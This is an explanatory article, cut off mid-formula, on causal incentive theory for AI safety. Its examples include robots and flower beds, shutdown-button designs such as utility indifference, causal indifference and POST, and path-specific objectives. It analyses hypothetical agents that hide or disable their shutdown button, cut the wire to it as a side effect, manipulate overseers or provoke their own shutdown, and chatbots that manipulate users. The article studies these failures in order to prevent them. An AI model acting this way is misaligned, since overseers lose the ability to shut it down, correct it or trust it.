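# Indifference, non-influence and absence of control incentives as distinct safety properties of AI agents

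## Three properties and how they come apart

Indifference, non-influence and the absence of a control incentive are three properties that an AI agent can have with respect to a variable, meaning some part of the world such as a shutdown button, a user's opinions or a bed of flowers. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions to score well on an objective. It is indifferent to a variable if its objective gives the same score to outcomes that differ only in that variable. It exerts no influence on the variable if the variable has the same probability distribution as it would under a stated baseline policy, such as doing nothing. It lacks a control incentive if its effect on the variable does not change its expected score.

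AI safety researchers are interested in all three properties because it is hard to specify exactly what people want from an open-ended task, and a capable system may do harm while pursuing a slightly wrong objective. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes the worst case, in which the system ignores or manipulates an instruction to shut down. A designer who cannot perfect the objective may still hope to stop the agent from interfering with the few things that matter most. But "not interfering" could mean any of the three properties, and a design that has one can lack the other two. Distinguishing them requires tools from the study of causation.

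### Diagrams, models and nested counterfactuals

A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. Each node is a variable, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. Some nodes are decisions, which the agent sets. Some are utilities, whose sum the agent tries to maximize. The rest are other facts about the world. An arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, the forecast informs his decision, the sprinkler affects the grass, and the greenness of the grass is his utility.

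The diagram shows that the sprinkler affects the grass, but not by how much or in which direction. To calculate anything, one needs a structural causal influence model (SCIM), a form that Carey traces to the statistician A. P. Dawid. In a SCIM, every variable except the decision has a function that computes its value from its parents in the diagram and its own random background factor. The background factors are independent and have a known probability distribution. Instead of a fixed function, the decision has a policy chosen by the agent, which is a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Once the policy is chosen, a draw of the background factors, written ε, determines the value of every other variable. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total utility.

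With a complete model, we can also compute counterfactuals. The value a variable X would have had if the agent had chosen d is written X_d, and we compute it by replacing the agent's policy with the constant d. For control incentives, we also need a nested counterfactual, U_{X_d}, which is the utility that would result if only X were set to the value it would have had under decision d. To compute it, we first run the model with the decision set to d and record the value x that X takes. We then run the model again with the same background factors and the agent's actual policy, but force X to equal x. This way, the alternative decision affects utility only through X.

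*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the nested counterfactual with a lecturer who can put a lecture online. The choice affects attendance, which affects test results. If the lecture in fact took place in the hall, the nested counterfactual is the test results that would follow a lecture in the hall with the attendance an online lecture would have had. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same quantity by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts through every other route, and asking whether the first copy affects utility.

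### The control incentive

The definition in current use comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, who call the concept an instrumental control incentive. Fix a decision context, meaning a particular state of what the agent observes. There is a control incentive on X in that context if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | context] ≠ E[U | context].

The right-hand side is the utility the agent can expect. The left-hand side is the utility it could expect if its effect on X had been that of decision d, with everything else unchanged. The formula does not specify d, but the 2020 paper requires that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some alternative decision d in some context that can actually arise.

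Because the condition uses "≠", an effect on X counts whether it lowers or raises the agent's utility. A change in X that doesn't affect utility does not count, even if every optimal policy produces it.

A diagram admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, so this can be checked from the diagram alone. Mr Jones can have a control incentive on the grass because a path runs from the sprinkler through the grass to his utility. He can't have one on the weather, even if he would like to control it, because no path runs from the sprinkler to the weather.

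Here is the proof in outline. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_d equals X for every d. If no path leads from X to utility, then forcing X to some value does not change utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal in every model with that diagram. For the converse, suppose the diagram contains a path from the decision through X to utility. Build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X is forced to the value it would have had under decision 0, every later variable on the path becomes 0, and so does utility. So at least one model with that diagram contains a control incentive.

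### The impact incentive

An agent can do damage that it has no use for. To cover this, Carey's thesis defines an impact incentive, which ignores the reason for a change and asks whether optimal behaviour brings the change about. The definition requires three choices from whoever applies it: a baseline policy b, a measure of distance δ, and a threshold c greater than zero. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

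E[δ(X^π(ε), X^b(ε))] > c for some setting ε of the background factors,

where X^π is the value of X under the optimal policy and X^b its value under the baseline. (As printed, the definition ranges over variables that are *not* downstream of the decision. That must be a slip, since no policy can move those.)

The graphical test for an impact incentive is looser than the one for control. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. The utility node is needed because an impact incentive requires every optimal policy to depart from the baseline. If the decision had no effect on utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline. Any node that passes the control test also passes this one. The additional nodes are downstream of the decision but have no path to a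 utility node.

Non-influence is close to the absence of an impact incentive but differs from it in two ways. First, an impact incentive exists only if every optimal policy affects X. If two policies tie for best and only one leaves X alone, there is no impact incentive, but the agent may still follow the other. Second, Carey compares X under different policies case by case, with the same background factors, whereas non-influence compares distributions. An agent that turns over every fair coin after it lands changes each outcome but not the distribution. Carey points out that comparing distributions has a practical advantage because experiments can measure them, while nobody can observe what X would have been on a particular occasion under a policy the agent did not follow.

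Indifference is the easiest of the three properties to define. With utility written as a function of all the other variables, the agent is indifferent to X if changing X while holding the rest fixed never changes utility. If no arrow runs directly from X to a utility node, the agent is indifferent to X. X may still affect utility indirectly, through another variable that the objective counts, and the second variant of the example below depends on such an indirect effect.

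### A delivery robot and a flower bed

Suppose a robot carries a parcel to a house. It earns 10 if it crosses a garden and 8 if it goes by road. X is the state of the flowers in the garden, either standing or trampled. In the baseline, the robot stays in its depot, so the flowers stand.

In variant (a), the flowers are in the robot's path. The robot's reward depends only on its route, so it crosses the garden, tramples the flowers and receives 10. In the nested counterfactual, the robot still crosses the garden, but the flowers are as they would have been if it had taken the road. They are still standing and the robot still receives 10, so it has no control incentive. It does have an impact incentive, because the only optimal policy flattens flowers that would otherwise have stood. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives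 an everyday example with the same structure. Exercise improves a person's fitness and also dirties their gym clothes, but dirtying the clothes some other way would not make the person fitter.

Variant (b) moves the flower bed so that it blocks the short way. A robot that chooses the garden must now flatten the flowers to pass, or it gets stuck and earns 0. The pay scheme is the same as before and has no term for flowers. If two outcomes have the same delivery and differ only in the flowers, the objective ranks them equally, so the robot is as indifferent as it was in (a). But the path now runs from the decision through the flowers and the delivery to the pay. If the flowers stayed as they would have been had the robot taken the road, it would earn 0 instead of 10. The robot therefore has a control incentive on the flowers, even though it is indifferent to them. This is the formal version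 of what AI safety researchers call an instrumental goal.

In variant (c), the owner returns the flower bed to its old place, where it blocks nothing, and subtracts 3 from the robot's score if the flowers are trampled. The garden route now scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the road 8, so the robot takes the road. The flowers stay intact, just as they would have if the robot had never left the depot, so the owner has achieved non-influence. But if the robot took the road and the flowers were trampled anyway, it would score 8 − 3 = 5 instead of 8. This difference means there is a control incentive, which variant (a) lacked. The robot protects the flowers because their condition affects its score. Carey similarly observes that impact penalties, which lower an agent's score when a variable departs from its baseline, give the agent a control incentive on that variable.

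Variant (d) lowers the fine to 1. The garden is now worth 9 and the road 8, so the robot crosses the garden and tramples the flowers. Indifference is absent, because the objective ranks trampled flowers below standing ones, though not far enough below to change the route. A control incentive is present, because the robot's effect on the flowers changes its utility, in this case by lowering it from 10 to 9. If the robot could choose what happened to the flowers separately from its route, it would spare them. The definition of a control incentive covers only whether such a choice would matter, not which way the agent would choose or whether it can act on the preference without giving up something it values more.

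In variant (e), the fine is 3 again, and the garden has a fence that the robot cannot pass. A neighbour's dog gets in on one day in ten and tramples the flowers, and the fine applies whoever did it. Turning towards the garden now earns nothing, so the robot goes by road and can expect 8 − 0.3 = 7.7. It would be better off by 0.3 if it could keep the dog out, but it can't, because no arrow leads from its decision to the flowers. It therefore has neither a control incentive nor an impact incentive on the flowers, although its objective is not indifferent to them.

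| Variant | Garden / road is worth | Route | Indifferent to the flowers | Leaves them as under the baseline | No control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) flowers under the wheels | 10 / 8 | garden | yes | no | yes |
| (b) bed blocks the way | 10 / 8 | garden | yes | no | no |
| (c) fine of 3 | 7 / 8 | road | no | yes | no |
| (d) fine of 1 | 9 / 8 | garden | no | no | no |
| (e) fence, fine of 3 | closed / 7.7 | road | no | yes | yes |

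The table shows that none of the three properties implies either of the others. Indifference does not imply non-influence (a) or the absence of control incentives (b). Non-influence does not imply indifference or the absence of control incentives (c for both). The absence of control incentives does not imply non-influence (a) or indifference (e).

An agent can also have any two of the properties without the third. Rows (a) and (e) show this for two of the three pairs. For the last pair, suppose there is no fine and the robot's pay depends only on the delivery. The robot steers by the standing flowers, which mark the edge of the road. The garden has turned to mud, so crossing it would earn only 7. The robot takes the road instead, earns 8 and leaves the flowers alone. If the flowers had been flat, it would have lost its way and earned 6. The robot is therefore indifferent to the flowers and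 does not change them, but it still has a control incentive on them.

Variant (c) also shows that a claim about impact means little unless the baseline is specified. When Carey introduces the impact incentive, he writes that it applies to every variable with a control incentive. This is true of the graphical tests. It is also true of (c) if the baseline is crossing the garden, because the robot departs from that baseline by sparing the flowers. But it is false if the baseline is staying in the depot, since the robot has a control incentive on the flowers and leaves them exactly as they were.

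### What would restore an implication

Each failure in the example has a specific cause, and an assumption that removes the cause brings the implication back.

Indifference does rule out a control incentive on X if nothing that the objective counts lies downstream of X. Then no path leads from X to utility, so by the graphical test there is no control incentive. The condition fails in (b), where the delivery lay downstream of the flowers. This is a demanding assumption about the world, and the designer has to check it by examining the agent's environment, because reading the objective is not enough.

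Non-influence rules out a control incentive if it holds for every action available to the agent, not just the one it picks. If X takes the same value whatever the agent does, then X_d equals X, so the formula gives no control incentive. The fence in (e) achieves this, but the fine in (c) does not, because the robot could have trampled the flowers and chose not to for the sake of its pay.

Inferring non-influence from the absence of a control incentive requires two assumptions. The agent must be able to leave X at its baseline value without altering anything else that affects its score, and it must break ties in favour of doing so. A robot that could lift its wheels over the flowers without lowering its score, and did so whenever it had no reason not to, would spare the flowers in (a). Real side effects are troublesome because useful actions so often cause them. Under the same two assumptions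 and the one about downstream variables, indifference also implies non-influence.

The absence of a control incentive is informative about indifference only over the values of X that the agent can bring about, and only if the agent's gains and losses through X do not cancel. A robot that is fined 1 for trampling flowers but saves 1 because flat ground is quicker to cross would have no control incentive, even though it is not indifferent to the flowers. There seem to be no similarly modest conditions under which indifference can be inferred from non-influence, because a robot that spares the flowers to protect its reward behaves identically to one that never had a reason to go near them.

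### What a diagram permits and what a model contains

Variants (c) and (d) have the same diagram, with arrows from the decision to the flowers, from the flowers to the pay and from the decision to the pay. They differ only in one number, but that changes whether the flowers live, so you can't tell from the arrows alone whether they will.

In general, Carey notes, the graphical tests can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present. If a diagram lacks the required path, no model with that diagram has the incentive, whatever its numerical values, but finding the path shows only that some model with that diagram has it. How often the incentive is present when the diagram allows it remains an open question. Carey thinks an answer might resemble a known result in causal statistics, that variables connected in a graph are nearly always statistically dependent. The tests also don't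 measure strength, so a diagram can't distinguish a tiny incentive from one that dominates the agent's behaviour.

They assume that someone has drawn the arrows correctly. Everitt, Carey and colleagues argue that this is easier to do for artificial agents than elsewhere, because many of the arrows follow from the designer's choices about the system and its objective. It is still difficult when the structure of the environment is unknown or changes as the agent acts.

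A more troubling problem is that the verdict can depend on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey takes an example from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, its action affects the next state of the world, which affects the reward, so the next state passes the test for a control incentive. If we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the next state becomes a side effect, because the estimate depends on the present state and the action, not on the next state. The test now finds no control incentive, although the machine is physically the same. Carey concedes that any harm it does to the next state may be just as finely tuned to the objective as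 before. Everitt, Fox and colleagues report a similar failure in systems where one component chooses actions and another scores them. The first component behaves as though it were trying to control the state, although the single-agent test finds no incentive. The claim that a system "has no control incentive" is therefore about a model of the system, so it matters who drew the agent's boundaries and where.

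Carey and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that the lack of an incentive to control one variable is useful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a robot that gains from flattening soil will also flatten the flowers growing there, even if it gains nothing from flattening them.

All the definitions so far cover a single decision. Variant (b) avoided this limit by treating "flatten the bed, then cross" as one plan, which is legitimate but hides which step carries the incentive. With several decisions, whether there is an incentive at one of them can depend on what the agent does at the others. In Carey's example, an agent opens a lock whose two digits are both 9. It has a control incentive on the second digit if it enters 9 first, but if it enters 8 first, nothing it does with the second digit matters. Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive,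 according to whether it holds for all policies or only some, and whether the policies considered are only the optimal ones or all of them. A single-decision test can still rule out all four versions if it finds no incentive in a diagram that treats every other decision as a chance event.

### Older names for the same things

The terminology changed several times within a few years, so a result in an older paper may not mean what a similar-sounding result means in a newer one. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues defined an "intervention incentive" on a variable X as present whenever the agent could get more utility if it were given control over X. Decision theorists had long called this the value of control. The definition includes variables the agent cannot affect. They acknowledged that, read literally, an incentive on such a variable gives the agent nothing to do, as when we wish gravity were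 weaker. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that this definition overstates the incentives that shape behaviour. Under it, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even when no move could make that happen. They replaced it with "control incentive", which requires that the agent's own decision be able to affect the variable. In variant (e), the agent has an intervention incentive on the flowers behind the fence but no control incentive on them.

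The 2021 paper added "instrumental" to the term to show that controlling the variable is a means for the agent to gain utility, and "control incentive" is now the short form. A chapter of Carey's June 2024 thesis extended the definition from single variables to sets of variables, compared it with formal accounts of intent, and introduced impact incentives. The chapter was under review as a paper at the time.

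## A shutdown button the agent does not care about

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can do more for that goal while it is running. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose motives are uncertain and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. The detonator doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI can interfere with the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead proposed an AI that has nothing to gain from interfering.

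An agent can also fail by seeking shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that if shutting down scores too well, an agent that can't reach its own button may deliberately cause harm to get someone to press it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, takes this worry less seriously and defends building agents that want to be shut down, since one that found a way to escape human control would then switch itself off without hurting anyone. Finally, an agent that leaves the button alone may still keep working after someone presses it, or stop while the machines it started keep running.

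Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they use a shutdown button as a small test case. They wanted a utility function that makes the agent shut down when the button is pressed, but gives it no reason to prevent or cause a press. Any other agents it builds should also obey the button, and otherwise it should do its normal work. They argue that penalizing the agent for blocking the button isn't enough, because it still has an incentive to do what the penalty forbids and will look for loopholes. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because it burns bread.

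### The compensating term

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The normal utility function, U_N, scores the work the agent is supposed to do, and the shutdown utility function, U_S, scores how well it shuts down. The obvious design uses U_N if the programmers don't press the button and U_S if they do.

Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent, a proper shutdown is worth 1 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can hide the button, which loses it 0.5 in work but lowers the chance of a press to 10%. Without compensation, the agent does much better in expectation by hiding the button.

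| Action | Chance of a press | Score without a press | Score after a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, no compensation | 50% | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Hide the button, no compensation | 10% | 9.5 | 1 | 8.65 |
| Leave the button, with compensation | 50% | 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 10 |
| Hide the button, with compensation | 10% | 9.5 | 1 + 8.5 = 9.5 | 9.5 |

Raising the value of a shutdown to 20 gives the agent an incentive to cause a press instead of preventing one. Its expected value is 15 if it leaves the button alone, but 18.95 if it gives up 0.5 units of value from its work to raise the chance of a press to 90%.

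A fixed payment of 9 would balance this example, but not for long. As Soares and colleagues note, an agent that wins the lottery can suddenly do much more by staying on, and one that suffers a loss may prefer to be shut down. The payment therefore has to depend on what the agent has done. For a first action a, the compensating term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

and the agent receives U_S + f(a) after a press. The first part pays the agent what it would have expected to earn if it had carried on. The second part takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down. In a longer problem, the designer needs such a term for every possible history of actions and observations.

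The expected score of an action is now E[U_N | no press; a], whatever the chance of a press. Before the agent observes the button, it behaves exactly like a normal agent that is sure nobody will press the button. After a press, the second action can't change f(a), so the agent maximises U_S and shuts down.

The causal influence diagram still contains a path from the first action through the button to utility, so the graphical test permits a control incentive, but there is none in this example. If the agent's action stays the same but the button behaves as if the agent had hidden it, the chance of a press falls from 50% to 10%, and the agent's expected utility remains 10. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) cites the absence of a control incentive on the instruction as an established property of indifference methods. The effects cancel only if a press gives no information about how well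 things are otherwise going for the agent. One of the failures below occurs when this condition is broken.

Utility indifference is also not quite the same as the indifference defined earlier. It makes the agent's average score equal with and without a press, but if the agent keeps working after a press, its objective may score an outcome very differently from the same outcome without the press.

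Some learning algorithms have a similar property without a compensating term. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes work by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau on agents that people can interrupt for a few rounds at a time. A Q-learner values a state by the best action available in it, so an interruption doesn't teach it that the state was bad. Sarsa, a related algorithm, learns from what actually happens next and may start avoiding states where people interrupt it, though a small change to its update rule fixes this. Neither result covers an agent that can rewrite its own code.

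### The cut wire

Suppose an indifferent agent has two plans. Plan A earns 10 and happens to cut the wire from the button to the motors the agent has started. Plan B earns 9.9 and leaves the wire intact. If someone presses the button, the motors keep running under plan A, where U_S is −1000, and stop under plan B, where U_S is 0.

The compensating term for plan A is 10 − (−1000) = 1010, so after a press the agent expects −1000 + 1010 = 10. For plan B the term is 9.9, so after a press the agent expects 0 + 9.9 = 9.9. The plans are also worth 10 and 9.9 without a press, so the agent picks A. It would still pick A if the runaway motors scored minus a billion, because the compensating term would grow to match.

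The agent cuts the wire as a side effect, much as the delivery robot runs over the flowers, and not to disable the button. It would choose just as readily if plan A were the one that spared the wire. The absence of a control incentive on the button does not prevent the cut, which has the same effect as sabotage for the person who presses the button.

Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, if one action beats another by any amount under U_N, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is under U_S. They imagine an agent on a construction project that writes the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt when the button is pressed, but it won't use any computing time to do so. The same goes for new processes it starts and for changes to its own code. They regard this failure as harder to repair than the others because it is closely tied to how the method works.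 An agent that behaves exactly like a normal agent until the button is pressed can't also make sacrifices to prepare for the press.

Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. Anything that lowers the utility of a future shutdown raises the compensation by the same amount, so an agent that can modify itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function. A designer could make the agent ignore future changes in the compensation, but then its present and future versions would use different compensation terms, and it would disapprove in advance of choices it will later make.

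### Pressing the button on bad news

In the second failure in the 2015 paper, the agent has an incentive to cause its own shutdown. Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the compensating term raises the agent's utility after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected utility from 5 to 10.

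Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the agent acts as if pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. With more at stake, it might take wild gambles and arrange for the button to be pressed after every outcome except the best one. If it can't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage whenever it is disappointed, so that people shut it down. It also has a motive to remove anything that would cause the button to be pressed after good news, including programmers' habit of switching it off when it gets something it badly wants.

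The arm creates a control incentive on the button, despite the compensating term. Suppose the agent has built the arm, but presses come at random half the time, as they might have without it. The agent would still expect a score of 10 after a press but only 5 without one, an average of 7.5 instead of 10. The claim that utility indifference removes control incentives therefore holds only if the press is independent of everything else that affects the score, whatever the agent does, and an agent that can build an arm can violate that condition.

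A later note, *indifference utility functions*, offers a different compensating term. It lets the button change the agent's utility from u to v but allows for a small chance that the change won't go through. The compensation is

C = E(u | press, no change) − E(v | press, change).

Both expectations now assume that the button is pressed. In the coin example, the button is pressed exactly when the coin lands tails, where u is 0, so the arm is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as watching. This agent acts as if the change will fail, not as if nobody will press the button. If it could influence when the change fails, it would have a reason to do so, but it still gains nothing from the wire.

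Arbital considers another repair, in which the agent gives each case a fixed weight whatever the actual chances, for example 75% to its normal utility without a press and 25% to its shutdown utility after one. Plan A then scores 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1000 = −242.5 and plan B scores 7.425, so this agent does leave the wire intact. But it can still manage the news by buying a lottery ticket and committing to press the button if the ticket loses. It will then behave as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

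Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, removes both problems in these examples. The agent adds its expected normal utility if an outside intervention kept the button unpressed to its expected shutdown utility if an outside intervention pressed it. Because the intervention overrides the arm, the coin is worth 5 with or without an arm. Plan A scores 10 − 1000 and plan B scores 9.9 + 0, so the agent leaves the wire alone. This improves on the 2015 method but may have a drawback of its own. An earlier rule by Chris Olah and Taylor intervenes on the button in the same way. Arbital's discussion of that rule raises the suspicion that such an agent could misbehave because it ignores the true correlation between the button and other events, and may then treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

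These examples involve one agent with one button, but Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, describes two self-driving cars training for a race on an icy track. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it, so that it won't learn to avoid ice that the real race won't have. The compensation makes both cars indifferent to being braked. But the second car, which has a 40% chance of winning, discovers that it can force the first onto the ice and win for certain. Armstrong proposes compensating both cars for the interruption. The first car's expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0, so it receives 0.6. The second car's rises from 0.4 to 1, so it loses 0.6. Neither car then gains or loses from the interruption. David Manheim objected in a comment that the designer must know a great deal about every agent to calculate these amounts, and that an agent that joined later could make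 them wrong.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent that does not care about its shutdown button may still do harm because the person who could press it doesn't realise they should, so Carey and Everitt judge shutdown by what happens to the human. In their model, the agent makes a first decision, a person requests shutdown or doesn't, the agent makes a second decision, and then it either shuts down or continues. The person's utility is determined at the end, with 0 as the neutral level.

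They illustrate the model with a chatbot. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and a shutdown is worth 0 to all of them. The users know which group they are in, but the chatbot can manipulate them into requesting the opposite of what is good for them. If it does as they ask without manipulating them, the average user gains ½. If it manipulates them first and then obeys, the average user loses ½, so obedience alone doesn't guarantee that users benefit.

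Carey and Everitt state three conditions. An agent is obedient if it would be certain to shut down in response to any request, including requests that nobody actually makes. If H = 0 denotes a request and S = 0 a shutdown, this condition is P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where do(H = 0) means that an intervention sets H to 0. A weaker version covers only requests that actually occur, so an agent can satisfy it by preventing anyone from making one.

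The overseer is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, on the information they have, shutting down would be better for them than letting the agent continue. They may also request it when continuing would be better. The agent has to act in a way that ensures this vigilance, which it can't do if it deceives the overseer about its plans and leaves them with no reason to object.

Caution rules out agents that make themselves so indispensable that even a well-informed person would not dare to switch them off. An agent is cautious if it can shut down at any point without leaving the person worse off in expectation than the neutral level, that is, if E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

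Together, the conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. When a shutdown would be better for the person, the vigilant overseer asks for one and the obedient agent complies. In all other situations, letting the agent continue is at least as good as a shutdown. Overall, the person therefore does no worse than if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0. The guarantee rules out net harm in expectation, but it still allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt say that an agent could cure cancer and also manipulate someone into giving it more computing power, as long as the good outweighed the bad.

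An agent that knows what people want still needs their instructions in case they change their minds. Suppose the chatbot manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down in exactly the right cases, and the average user gains ½, as with the honest chatbot. But if the users changed their minds and wanted only that it obey them, it would score −1 every time, which is worse than shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent stays at least as good as a shutdown under every such change of mind that leaves the overseer vigilant, if and only if the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance.

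Utility indifference provides very little of this by itself. Carey and Everitt show that it produces the weaker kind of obedience, along with vigilance and caution, but only under four assumptions. The first, which secures vigilance, is that the overseer stays vigilant when the agent pursues its normal goal as if no shutdown request could come. The second is that the agent remains able to shut down when it behaves this way. The third is that the agent considers both a request and its absence possible under every policy. The fourth, which secures caution, is that shutting down never leaves the overseer below the neutral level. The cut wire violates the second assumption, so the agent can't obey, however strongly its later decision favours obeying.

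Causal indifference produces full obedience under weaker assumptions. An obedient policy only has to exist, because the agent then has a reason to find it. But we still have to assume vigilance and caution, because an agent that doesn't try to influence the request has no motive to explain its plans to the person who must decide whether to make it.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that meets all three conditions by having the agent maximise its reward only among the policies that satisfy them. However, vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility function, and a designer who could specify that function would have much less need of a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits for the overseer, but leave open how close these must be to be safe.

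### Agents that do not compare long runs with short ones

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from the agent's preferences instead of a compensating reward. In work from 2024 and 2025, he proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers a productive hour to an idle hour and a productive day to an idle day, but it has no preference between any hour and any day.

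A POST agent does not rank an hour against a day at all, so it still has no preference for the hour when the hour is made slightly better. A compensating term instead creates a tie, and an agent that valued the two equally would prefer the slightly better hour to the day.

The training method rewards the agent for doing well at whichever run length it chooses, but reduces the reward each time it repeats a length within a series of runs. To get the most reward, the agent has to vary the length at random and work effectively at each one. Thornley and his colleagues tested this in small gridworlds, where an agent collects coins and can delay its own shutdown, and the agents learned to do both. These are toy environments, so choosing lengths at random there is modest evidence about what a far more capable agent would prefer.

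The theoretical result matters more for the button. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how probable each run length is, a property he calls Neutrality+. Suppose an agent that complies with shutdown gets a utility of 5 in a short run and 10 in a long one, and has a 10% chance of a long run. If it resists, it gets 4 or 9 but raises the chance of a long run to 90%. An ordinary agent resists, because resisting has an expected utility of 8.5 and complying only 5.5. A Neutrality+ agent complies, because complying gives more utility at either length.

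Such an agent won't sacrifice anything to change when it is shut down, but it may still change the time by accident. If plan A involves cutting the wire and earns 10, while plan B earns 9.9, whatever the length of the run, the agent chooses A and cuts the wire, just as the utility-indifferent agent does. The longer run that results doesn't affect the choice. Arbital's lottery example also looks like a danger if the agent estimates its prospects at each length by conditioning on that length, because it could then arrange for bad outcomes to occur in the runs that matter less to it.

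POST does let the designer protect the wire by training the agent to prefer, among runs of equal length, those in which the wire survives. If that preference is worth more than 0.1, the agent chooses plan B and still has no preference about when the shutdown comes. Without this added preference, POST would not protect the wire.

### What the button needs

To stop an agent from preventing or provoking a press of the shutdown button, the designer has to remove the agent's control incentive on the press. An agent without that incentive may still ignore the instruction to shut down, so its behaviour must also depend on whether the instruction comes. Carey says there is a response incentive on a variable if the variable influences the agent's decision under every optimal policy. Utility indifference creates this dependence through the shutdown function, which takes over after a press, but the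 agent's response has no effect if the signal no longer reaches the motors.

The agent therefore also needs a reason to keep the button working and to build the same response into any successor. That reason is a control incentive on the wire. A causally indifferent agent has this incentive because cutting the wire lowers its score, but it has no control incentive on the press because its objective fixes the press by intervention. Removing every control incentive connected with shutdown would also remove the agent's reason to keep the button working.

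Designers must also decide how much work the agent should give up to keep its shutdown button functional. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. If the agent's reason to preserve the button is too weak, the agent goes back to cutting wires. In the example, plan B gives up 0.1 of normal work, so the causally indifferent agent accepts it only if the shutdown function counts a dead wire as a loss of more than 0.1.

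## A person blocking the path: acting as if a variable could not be influenced

A causally indifferent agent leaves its shutdown button alone because its objective treats a press as an event the agent cannot influence. The same idea can keep an agent from using people as a means to its ends. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this idea into a general method and tested it in a small environment called barging.

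In the barging example, an agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can't get past while they are there. The agent can also shove the person into the river, which gives no reward itself but opens the short way.

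An ordinary reward-maximising agent shoves the person, takes the short way and earns 10. Like the delivery robot that flattened a flower bed to get past, it is indifferent to the person's position but has a control incentive on it. The shove is also intentional by a test that Carey takes from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. By this test, the shove is intentional if a worse plan would have done just as well had the effect on the person been guaranteed. One such plan is to keep trying the short way without shoving, which would also have earned 10 if the person had been certain to end up in the river.

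The obvious remedy is to penalize shoving. If each shove subtracts 11 from the reward, shoving and taking the short way is worth −1, so the agent goes the long way. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this works in barging, but they are interested in variables for which nobody can write a suitable penalty. They call a variable delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily have bad results.

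The paper lists five reasons why a variable might be subtle. There may be no ethical ranking of its values, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine, as with a person's political views. People may agree that a ranking exists but not trust the designers to specify it. The agent may be able to disable the penalty, for instance if the variable is the code that calculates its reward. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if a trading system tried to move a market price. Or the designers may want a division of labour, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences. In all five cases, leaving the variable out of the reward isn't enough, as the barging example shows.

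### How the objective works

A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that do not run through the delicate variable. The designer constructs it in four steps:

1. Split the state of the world at each moment into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. In barging, Z is the person's position and S is everything else.
2. Choose a default action, ā, such as taking the long way.
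3. Estimate how Z would have evolved if the agent had taken the default action. This gives the values Z_ā.
4. Score each available action, a, by the total reward that would follow if a had its usual effects on everything else while Z took the values Z_ā. The agent picks the action with the highest score.

The agent's later decisions enter the calculation as a fixed policy, π, which is the one it expects to follow. The score is then

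U_{π, Z_ā, a},

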